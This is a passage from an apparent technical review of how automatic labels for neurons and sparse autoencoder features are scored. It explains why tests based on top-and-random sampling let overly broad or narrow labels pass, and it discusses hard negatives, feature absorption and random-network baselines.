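The numbers of random and activation-weighted test contexts in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* are the reverse of those in *SAEBench*. This may be an error in the description, because the paper otherwise follows the *SAEBench* procedure. If the numbers are correct, the feature fires on at least 12 of the 14 test contexts, compared with about four of 14 in *SAEBench*, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

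Puri and colleagues also write labels from top examples but test them on a wider range of activations. According to Boggust and colleagues, who reimplemented the test, 20% of the activating contexts come from the top activations, and the rest come evenly from four bands of the activation range: the lower half, the 50th to 75th percentile, the 75th to 95th, and the top 5%. About two fifths of the contexts therefore come from the top 5% of the range, but an overly narrow label still has many more chances to fail than in a test on top examples alone.

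Combining the ten top contexts with five sampled in proportion to activation is a reasonable compromise. In the invented example where a rare concept B fills the top of the list, the explainer would get about ten examples of B and four or five of the common concept A, so it would at least detect both. But it would get their proportions badly wrong, and five contexts give little coverage of the rest of the feature's range when it is varied. Delisle and Tan's recipe includes many more contexts from the lower part of the range, because 20 of its 30 come from the four quarters.

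Dugan and colleagues also group the contexts in the prompt into bands of activation strength, which shows the explainer how the text changes as the feature fires more weakly. In the food case, this might have let the explainer find the pattern in the strongest band and then check whether it continued in the others. To test the label, they have the scorer assign each of the 50 documents to a band or mark the feature as inactive. The score is the rank correlation between the scorer's answers and the correct ones. A label that fits only the strongest firings would lead the scorer to class weaker ones as inactive, which lowers the score.

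## Which tests let a wrong label pass?

A test can expose a wrong label only if it includes text on which the label fails. A label that is too narrow misses some of the text that activates the feature, and one that is too broad covers text that doesn't. The most common tests combine a feature's strongest activations with some random text, so they include little text of either kind.

### Predicting activations from a label

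OpenAI tested its labels for GPT-2 neurons by simulation scoring, the same token-by-token prediction that Paulo and colleagues later used. The scorer in this test is called the simulator. The score is the correlation between its predictions s and the real activations a, over the tokens of all the test passages together:

`r = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (s − s̄)² )`

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them leaves the score unchanged, so it measures only whether the simulator gets the relative heights right.

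*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university course notes, describes a more demanding test that OpenAI also used. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the model runs, and measures how much the model's output changes. This takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

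OpenAI reported scores on random text and also on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages, which researchers call top-and-random sampling. It added the mixture because a random sample contains too few firings to be representative, and because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no simple label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mixture had ten passages per neuron, five of each kind.

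The five top passages show whether the label fits the feature's strongest activations. The five random passages are meant to catch labels that are too broad, but they can only catch a label that fits a lot of text.

### The word "stop"

OpenAI found a "don't stop" neuron whose label, "stop", got a high score even though it was too broad and so had poor precision.

A test that uses random non-firing tokens can let a wrong label pass. Suppose that "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens, and that a feature fires on 100 of those occurrences and nowhere else. A researcher tests the label "stop" on 50 tokens where the feature fires and 50 random tokens where it doesn't. The label fits all 50 firing tokens. Only 900 of the 999,900 non-firing tokens are "stop", so the 50 random ones include 0.045 of them on average. The label is therefore right on about 99.95% of the tested tokens on average,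 and it makes no mistakes in about 96% of such tests. But its precision is 10%, because the feature doesn't fire on the other 900 occurrences of "stop".

Now suppose that 70 of the 100 firings come after "don't", and compare a label that is too narrow:

| | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 70% |
| Precision | 10% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the test | 99.95% | 85% |
| Correlation on the test | about 1 | 0.73 |
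| Correlation over the million tokens | 0.32 | 0.84 |

The broad label scores well above the other label on the test, but well below it on correlation over the whole text. Activations here are either 0 or 1, so if firing is rare, this correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall. The research group EleutherAI uses nearly the same pair of labels to illustrate the two ways a label can fail, and describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall.

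A label can be much broader than "stop" and still pass. The 50 random tokens have an even chance of including one that wrongly fits the label only if the label fits about 1.4% of all non-firing tokens, or 13,800 per million. Such a label would have a precision below 1%.

OpenAI's test uses whole passages, so it is somewhat more likely to catch a wrong label. Five random passages of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, and at least one of those tokens would be "stop" in about a quarter of tests. But if the feature fires once in each of the five top passages, a single wrong prediction lowers the correlation only to about 0.91.

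Gao and colleagues warn that this kind of failure gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become sparser and more specific. If the feature fired on only 10 of the 1,000 occurrences of "stop", the label's precision would fall to 1%, but its accuracy on the same kind of test would still be 99.95%.

### Labels that had already passed

Huang and colleagues measured how wrong OpenAI's high-scoring labels were. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose labels had scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 labels are the top 0.6% of OpenAI's labels.

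To test precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and wrote a sentence around each one. Precision was the share of these on which the neuron fired. It averaged 0.64, so the neurons stayed inactive on 36% of the phrases that fit their labels. To test recall, GPT-3.5 judged whether text from a large corpus on which the neuron fires fit the label. Recall averaged 0.50, so the labels missed half of the firings. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. It was zero when labels were paired with neurons at random, so the labels do contain information about the neurons.

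The neuron labelled "days of the week" fires on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It also fires in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labelled as responding to four-digit years, fires on 1959 but not on 2003.

The low precision has the same cause as in the "stop" case. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

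`1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.5%`

and otherwise a label with a precision of 50% can get a perfect score.

The low recall has a different cause, which is that the test's firings come almost entirely from the top of the neuron's range. Weaker ones appear only if a random passage contains them. A label written from top examples is therefore tested mostly on more top examples. In the invented mixture where a rare concept B fills the top of the list, the label "B" has a recall of 5% but would do very well on this test. Huang and colleagues used a strict standard, counting any activation above zero as a firing, so some of the missed firings are probably weak ones that a researcher might ignore.

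They also found a correlation of −0.1 between OpenAI's score and their own F1 score. All 300 labels had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect. The result still shows that a researcher can't use OpenAI's score to pick out the best of the high-scoring labels.

### Right passage, wrong token

A label can also pass by describing the subject of the top passages without identifying the words that matter. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the simulation score into two parts:

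`r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂`

The first part depends on r_w, the correlation between predicted and real activations after subtracting each passage's average. The second depends on r_b, the correlation between the passages' predicted and real averages. η runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the variation in the real activations lies between passages, and η̂ is the same measure for the predictions. A simulator that predicts a single value for each passage can score as high as η.

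Mixing top passages with random ones creates large differences between passages. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's data, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4, the simulator OpenAI had used, scored only 0.160. Chen also tried a rule that ignores the label and predicts activity on every token of the five top passages, which OpenAI's files list first. This rule scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 can't have used it, because it did not know the order of the passages. But a label such as "text about football" can give a simulator much the same information, because it separates football passages from random ones even if the neuron fires only on the commas in the football passages.

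The test rejects labels unrelated to the neuron. Chen ran another simulator, a commercial model called Jev, on the same neurons. It scored 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 when the labels were shuffled among the neurons. Most labels that pass by mistake are partly right.

The fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small also contain a shortcut. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gives an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and found no sign that the language models were using this shortcut.

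A wrong label can also pass by chance, and a good one can fail. In experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, simulation scores were even less repeatable than detection scores. When they redrew the examples for the same autoencoder features, the reliability of the simulation scores was −0.02 for Pythia-160M and −0.05 for Apertus-8B, where 1 would mean that every feature kept its score.

### Two sanity tests

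Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) asked in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* which scores can detect a label that is too narrow or too broad. Their example has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

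When the right label for a neuron is "pet", "animal" also gets perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" also get perfect precision. Only "pet" gets a perfect overlap, which is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

Their two tests turn this example into a general procedure. Both tests represent a label as a list c with one entry per input, 1 where the label fits and 0 where it doesn't, and start from a list that is correct for the neuron.

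- The missing-labels test changes each 1 to 0 with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s as before. With n inputs, of which |c| fit the label, each 0 becomes a 1 with probability |c| / (n − |c|). This imitates a label that is too broad.

A sound scoring method should give a lower score in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A method passes if this happens more than 90% of the time on both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that match their labels perfectly. The real neurons came from eight pairings of a vision or language model with a dataset.

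The table gives results for the real neurons. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. This column shows how well each score ranks correct pairings of neuron and label above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons |
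|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
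| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |

Of the 18 scores, only those in the last five rows passed. The two correlation rows use the same formula, so their results differ only because of the choice of inputs. For the top-and-random version, Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. On the known neurons, this version did no better than recall alone, so the random inputs added nothing useful.

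Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on firing and non-firing inputs. Detection and fuzzing estimate the same kind of quantity when run with equal numbers of each, as Paulo et al. did, so they share its weakness against broad labels. Oikarinen et al. report that Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. scored their autoencoder features with a rank correlation on top-and-random samples. That score also failed both tests and reached only 0.342 on the known neurons.

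Labels added at random may not resemble real broad labels. Another test, on an image classifier, therefore replaced each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary. Top-and-random correlation fell for 70% of neurons, compared with 47% when extra labels were added at random. Uniform correlation fell for nearly all neurons in both cases. Top-and-random sampling catches real broad categories somewhat more often than random extra labels, but still misses many of them.

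A score that fails the sanity tests is unreliable, but one that passes may still be poor for other reasons. Cosine similarity passes both tests, but its result on one set of known neurons fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation, which doesn't affect the neurons' function. They also caution that last-layer neurons may differ from those in the rest of a network, so the last column is weaker evidence than the sanity tests.

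Tests that generate new text from a label favour narrow labels. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such tests assume no other text contains the concept, although some does. They suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Why rare firing causes the failures

Oikarinen and colleagues traced the failures to how seldom a neuron fires. They simulated neurons that match a label perfectly, doubled the label as in the extra-labels test, and counted how often the score fell:

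| Share of inputs on which the neuron fires | Uniform correlation | Top-and-random correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% |

The last column is almost exactly the chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one of the extra labels. Doubling the label of a neuron that fires on a share γ of inputs adds wrong labels to another share γ, so this chance is

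`1 − (1 − γ)^25`

which gives 92.8% for γ = 10%, 22% for 1% and 2.5% for 0.1%. If none of the random inputs has an extra label, the doubled label and the correct one make identical predictions on the test, and no formula applied to those predictions can tell them apart.

Balanced accuracy fails for a related reason, even if the test covers every input. The doubled label is still right on all firing inputs and wrong on a share γ / (1 − γ) of the others, so the score drops by

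`γ / (2(1 − γ))`

For a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand, that is a drop of 0.0005, too small to notice. F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 however rarely the neuron fires, because precision measures wrong labels as a share of the few inputs that fit the label, rather than of the many that don't.

None of the real units in these tests was an autoencoder feature, but the argument applies even more strongly to features, because autoencoders are trained to make them sparse. The "example" feature in GPT-2 fires on 0.033% of tokens, which falls between the last two rows of the table.

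### What uniform sampling costs

Uniform sampling avoids the bias but needs a very large sample when a feature rarely fires. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 tokens contains no firings 37% of the time, and getting 50 firings takes about 50,000 tokens. The "example" feature needs about 150,000. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) mentions features that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, which would need more than 5 million.

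At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated for token-by-token prediction, scoring 100,000 features would cost at least $56,000 with 50,000 tokens per feature, and at least $5.6 million with 5 million tokens per feature. Gao and colleagues also describe precision as extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator.

Human raters cost even more. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) estimates that having three raters check every image in a dataset would cost about $600 to test one label for one vision neuron. The raters in the study were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a rater with that error rate would wrongly report it about 130 times for every image that contains it.

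A test can use fewer inputs if it oversamples the informative ones, then weights each input by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability in the actual sample. The weighting removes the bias, but it can't supply inputs that the sample lacks. In the "stop" test, each of the 50 firing tokens stands for two tokens of the text, and each of the 50 random ones stands for about 20,000. The label's true precision is 10%, but the test never gives that estimate. In 96 tests out of 100, the random tokens don't include "stop" and the estimate is 100%. In nearly all the others, they include one and the estimate is 0.5%.

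The choice of what to oversample affects how many ratings a test needs. The crowd-sourcing study draws an image more often when its activation and a cheap model's guess about the concept are both far from average. This matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer ratings, and a better way of combining the raters' answers cut the number by another factor of five. The cost fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

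But the method may not work as well for sparse features. For the invented "stop" feature, it would take over 99% of its samples from the 100 tokens where the feature fires and about 0.1% from the 900 other occurrences of the word, so it would almost never sample the cases where the label is wrong. It works better for vision neurons because their activations vary across all images, including those that don't contain the concept.

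For a sparse feature, sampling from text that fits the label is more efficient. Out of 50 random occurrences of "stop", the feature would fire on about five, which gives roughly the right precision from only 50 tokens. A text search finds those occurrences quickly. Finding text that fits "words that indicate progression" is harder, because a language model has to read the corpus. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using labels that a program can check, which were short word patterns with wildcards. This made both precision and recall easy to measure (one GPT-2 feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56), but such patterns can express far less than a label in English.

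## What do tests on typical examples still miss?

Testing a label on firing contexts from every activation decile gives a fair estimate of its recall. The estimate of precision also depends on contexts where the feature doesn't fire, which Paulo and colleagues, like most researchers, drew at random from the corpus. Random contexts rarely expose a label that is too broad. Choosing better firing examples doesn't help, because such a label makes its mistakes on text where the feature doesn't fire.

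*SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a system for writing labels, describes such a mistake. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about instructions for web development, but texts that a language model wrote to fit the label did not activate the feature. The feature responds to the programming language Dart and to names such as "package:flutter" and "Zone". A test with random non-firing contexts would probably not have exposed this error. Another feature's label was third-person singular verbs, but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* presents these two features to show that its own labels are better, so they show that such errors happen, but not that they are common.

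EleutherAI ran the same kind of test on 300 labels for a GPT-2 autoencoder. A language model read each label and wrote ten texts that should make the feature fire, but for a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the feature. Either the labels left out something critical about the context, or the model that wrote the texts was too weak. The test can also pass a label that is too broad. Given the label "stop", a model might write only sentences with "don't stop", and a feature that fires only on "don't stop" would then seem to fit the label.

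### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a context on which the feature doesn't fire, although it closely resembles those on which it does. For the invented "stop" feature, the hard negatives are the 900 occurrences of the word on which it stays silent. Here is what happens to the accuracy of the two labels if a researcher swaps some of the test's 50 random non-firing tokens for hard negatives:

| Hard negatives among the 50 non-firing tokens | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" |
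|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 85% |
| 5 | 95% | 85% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 50 | 50% | 85% |

Fifteen hard negatives are enough to cancel the broad label's lead. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, labels from typical examples also tended to be too broad, and they scored 0.02 higher on detection than labels from top examples. That lead might shrink or reverse against hard negatives, but the comparison can't show whether it would, because the non-firing contexts in the detection test were random.

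In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and ignore features with several unrelated meanings. They try to falsify each label using hard negatives, which are sentences similar to the relevant text that do not activate the feature. Their explainer also writes each label as separate components, which suits a feature with more than one meaning, and a tree-based procedure refines the label over several rounds. Both changes improved the labels, and the similar sentences exposed biases in existing labelling methods that the usual tests had missed.

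The mistakes a search finds depend on the kind of similarity it uses. Passages close in meaning to a page of Dart code would include pages of JavaScript, where the label "web development" fails. But a passage close in meaning to "don't stop now" might be "keep going", which doesn't contain the word "stop" and so can't show that the label "stop" is wrong. EleutherAI instead looked for features whose decoder directions are close to the original feature's, and used the text on which those neighbours fire. This might have caught the label "words beginning with 'sta'", if the separate feature for "state" lies nearby. But neighbouring features often fire together, so some of the supposed counterexamples activate the original feature too. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this and left the results in an appendix.

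A researcher can also have a model write hard negatives. In the study of reasoning features by Ma, Liang and colleagues, paraphrases that kept the reasoning but no longer activated the feature were hard negatives for the label "reasoning". Passages that activated the feature without containing any reasoning were a different kind of counterexample, because the label does not cover those activations.

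Accuracy on hard negatives doesn't estimate a label's precision. Suppose a label fits all 100 tokens on which a feature fires and only five others in the whole corpus, so its precision is 95%. A search for the five closest non-firing tokens may well return those five. The label would get all of them wrong, and so would the label "stop", whose precision is 10%. Hard negatives are useful for finding out how a label fails and for choosing between two labels on the same test, but scores from different sets of hard negatives can't be compared.

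Hard negatives are also more difficult for the scorer. Fuzzing already includes a kind of hard negative, since in some of its passages the feature really does fire but the wrong words are marked. In EleutherAI's early experiments, the scorer, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, completely failed to recognise these wrongly marked passages. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. A stronger scorer might have done better, but a low score on hard negatives can always be partly due to the scorer rather than the label.

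### Does the feature fire on similar text?

If a label fits a passage on which the feature is silent, the label may be too broad, or the feature may have failed to respond to something that it normally represents. A test that starts from a label can't separate these explanations. Tian and colleagues therefore left the label out and measured how often a feature fires on new text that resembles its examples. They did this in four steps:

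1. Search 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 contexts on which the feature fires, ten of them top examples.
2. Show these to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and have it write ten new texts with the same properties.
3. Run the new texts through the language model and the autoencoder.
4. Take the share of the ten on which the feature fires as its sensitivity.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave the model that wrote the new texts an automatic label for the feature as well as the examples. Its texts were less likely to activate the feature than when it saw only the examples. After reading samples, they put this down to labels that were too general and imprecise.

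The main results come from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled at random, 2,061 met the conditions for the test, and most of these had high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues also gave each feature an interpretability score by labelling it and scoring the label in the usual way. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. These 82 features score very well on the usual test, but they fail to activate on at least half of the text that looks just like their examples.

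With ten texts per feature, some low values could be chance. If all 1,347 well-scored features had a true sensitivity of 0.85, about 13 would still fail on at least five texts, but probably none would fail on eight or more. The low sensitivity is therefore real for most of the 82 features that failed on at least five texts (6% of the well-scored features) and for nearly all of the 23 that failed on eight or more (2%). Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24, so a high label score is weak evidence that a feature fires reliably.

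To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, people compared single texts with a feature's examples, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% of 24 real activating texts. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. With so few texts, the true gap could be as large as 20 points, but most of the failures were good imitations. The generated texts weren't copies either, since one shared a run of at least five tokens with a given example about 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two real examples.

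A text can look to a reader just like the examples that activate a feature and still lack what triggers it. In the reasoning study, the phrase "First, I need to" mattered where a reader would have seen planning. Imitations that kept the planning but dropped the phrase would never activate the feature, yet human raters would approve of them. Low sensitivity can therefore mean that the feature has gaps or that its real pattern is narrower than it looks. Either way, a person who labels the feature from these examples will probably write a label with low precision.

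The test probably makes features look more reliable than they are. The writer sees mostly top examples, so the new texts imitate the strongest part of the feature's range. In the mixture where a rare concept B fills the top of the list, nearly all the generated texts would be about B. The feature would fire on them and get a high sensitivity score, but the test would show almost nothing about A. Tian and colleagues also recorded only whether a feature fired, not how strongly, so even a very weak activation counted as a success.

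The test also excluded 79% of features from the autoencoders with a million features. To be included, a feature had to fire at least 15 times in the 2 million tokens and keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after Tian and colleagues shortened them. The remaining features are more common and don't depend on long contexts, which presumably makes them easier to label.

Tian and colleagues then repeated the test on 29 Gemma Scope autoencoders of different sizes, sampling 2,500 features from each. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so features in the larger autoencoders failed to activate on similar text about twice as often. The decline also appeared in smaller autoencoders of seven designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which were designed to avoid problems of scale. The comparison is less clean because the filter removed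 only 51% of features at the smaller size, but the excluded features were probably harder ones and are unlikely to reverse the result.

### Gaps that no label can remove

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified in *A is for Absorption* (2024). When an autoencoder has more features, a general one such as "mathematics" tends to split into specific ones such as "algebra" and "geometry". The general feature may survive but stop firing on text that one of the specific features covers.

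The training objective encourages this. Suppose that the language model represents mathematics by a direction p and algebra by a direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles. Text about algebra is also about mathematics, so its state is p + c, while the state for other mathematics is just p. The autoencoder could use one feature for each direction. On algebra, both would fire with an activation of 1, and the penalty would be 2λ. Or it could give the algebra feature a decoder direction that covers both:

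`(p + c) / √2`

This feature can rebuild the state for algebra alone, with an activation of √2. The penalty is then about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is just as good. The encoder can easily learn to keep the mathematics feature silent here. If its row for that feature is p − c, the activation is 1 on other mathematics and

`(p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0`

on algebra. An autoencoder that keeps only the k largest activations has the same incentive, because absorption leaves one more place for something else. The trick works because algebra never occurs without mathematics. If it did, the combined direction would add mathematics to text that has none, and the reconstruction would get worse.

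A feature might fire on geometry, calculus and arithmetic but not on algebra. If those three subjects appear at every activation strength, typical examples support the label "mathematics" as well as top ones do. The label has a recall of 100%, because every firing fits it. A list of firings can't show that algebra is missing, and random non-firing contexts are unlikely to show it either, since algebra is rare in ordinary text.

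A reader who discovered the gap could change the label to "mathematics except algebra". But a wide autoencoder may have dozens of specific features under one general one, and each could leave its own gap. These gaps depend on which other features the autoencoder happened to learn, so a reader couldn't predict them from knowing mathematics. Even a label that listed every gap would not remove them from the feature, which matters most to someone who wants to use it as a detector. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests, which people would want to fire on every such request. If a separate feature had absorbed requests about poisons, the general feature would miss them, however well its label scored.

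Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They trained classifiers that could use only k of the autoencoder's features. If the classifier's F1 score jumps when k rises from one to two, the autoencoder has split the letter between two features. This happened for L but not for N. After finding the features that represent each letter, they looked for words on which those features don't activate and a more specific feature takes their place. Across the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, absorption was more common in the wider ones and in those with fewer active features per token.

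This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity is lower in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active features. The two studies used different methods, though, and Tian and colleagues did not measure how much of the loss comes from absorption. First letters also form an unusually tidy hierarchy. "Sta" and "state" look like absorption in a wider setting, but confirming that would take the same kind of check.

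### Losing a place to other features

Some autoencoders have another source of gaps. If an autoencoder keeps only the k largest values on each token, a feature can drop out because others outrank it, even if its own value has hardly changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this with paraphrases. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it still fires on a paraphrase, given that it fired on the original:

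`S = E[ P(feature fires on paraphrase x′) ], over texts x on which it fires`

They trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 and varied both the number of features and k. Averaged over three sizes, the results for rare features were:

| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

A near-tie means that the k-th largest value exceeds the next one by less than 0.01. As k grows, the cutoff falls among many features with similar values, and a small change of wording can reorder them. In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th on the original text, just inside the cutoff, but fell to 155th on a paraphrase and was dropped. Average sensitivity stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 when the number of features changed from 3,072 to 12,288.

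Paraphrasing the text removed 94% of the firings whose values were nearest the feature's cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Top examples are usually far above the cutoff, where the feature is most reliable. Typical examples include some firings near the cutoff, but a label written from them can't predict which similar passages will fail to activate the feature, because that depends on what else is in the passage.

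These results seem to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity rises with the number of active features, but differences between the studies could explain this. Tian and colleagues imitated mostly strongly activating examples, which are unlikely to fall below a cutoff. They also averaged over all the features they tested, whereas the drop in GPT-2 was mainly in rare ones. Common features in GPT-2 fell only from 0.998 to 0.956 between the smallest autoencoder with k = 32 and the largest with k = 128. The effect of width may also be harder to see in GPT-2, because Tian and colleagues compared autoencoders with up to a million features, and a fourfold change between much smaller ones may be too little to show an effect.

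The exact values should not be applied to ordinary labelling, because Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's states over each whole text and ran the autoencoder on the average, while labellers look at single tokens. Their "rare" features fire on 0.5% to 5% of states. They left still rarer features out of their averaged results, probably including the "example" feature in GPT-2. Also, a feature for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word. Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether the lost features represented anything a person would recognise.

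A training penalty that applies when a feature active on the original text falls below its closest competitors on the paraphrase helped in some models. In GPT-2, it raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used for tuning and barely changed the reconstruction error, but these features still failed on almost half of the paraphrases. The gain was 1.7 points in a Qwen model, and there was none in Gemma 2 9b.

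### Good scores from random networks

A label can have high recall and precision and still describe something trivial. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. This erased what the models had learned, except in one version that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. They trained autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70b wrote the labels and took the fuzzing test.

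In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector at every occurrence of a token, and scores fell close to chance.

The control suggests why random models score well. In a random model, the word "river" still has the same vector each time it occurs, and random layers pass on much of this regularity. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for "river", and an explainer will label it correctly. Heap and colleagues checked how far each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples, using the entropy

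`H = −Σ p_t log p_t`

where p_t is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it stayed low, so their features mostly respond to one token or a few.

The entropy is calculated from top examples, so it shares their bias. The "example" feature would have an entropy of zero if calculated from only its 34 strongest contexts, even though it also fires on near-synonyms. The difference between trained and random models is probably real, but the measure may make some trained features look simpler than they are.

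A label like "the word 'river'" can be accurate for a feature in a random network. The experiment, however, undermines using a well-scored label as evidence that the model has learned the concept. Autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to show it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which some weights had to stay at or near their random starting values. For 200 features from each, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from up to 15 top examples. It was then tested on 50 contexts where the feature fired, at varying strengths, and 50 random contexts where it did not. The test therefore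 covered typical firings but included no hard negatives.

The fully trained autoencoder had an average label score of 0.90. An autoencoder whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.88, and its labels included "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high label score does not guarantee that the autoencoder has found meaningful features of the model.

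The 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. If r is the random starting direction and v is any direction at right angles to it, the decoder can move to

`d = 0.8 r + 0.6 v`

which meets the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a starting point close enough for a decoder direction to match a given feature exactly is practically zero. That is correct, but a similarity of 0.6 is within reach for almost any feature. The encoder, which decides where a feature fires, was also free to learn. A label describes only where the feature fires, so good labels are not surprising here.

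A harsher test fixes the encoder, so that each feature fires according to a random direction and training can adjust only the threshold and the decoder. About 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore distinguish this autoencoder from a trained one, whose average was 0.90. But if the sample is representative, about 22,000 of its 73,728 features would have passable labels, even though training didn't choose the directions they respond to. The BERT study found much the same for random directions. A researcher who saw only the best of these labels would have no reason to suspect that the encoder was random.

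## What can supplement or replace the top examples?

Several labels can fit even a good sample of typical examples, and a list of activating examples leaves out text on which the feature doesn't fire. A researcher with access to the model can also write new inputs and check whether the feature fires, switch the feature on and see how the output changes, or examine the feature's weights without any text.

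### Writing new inputs

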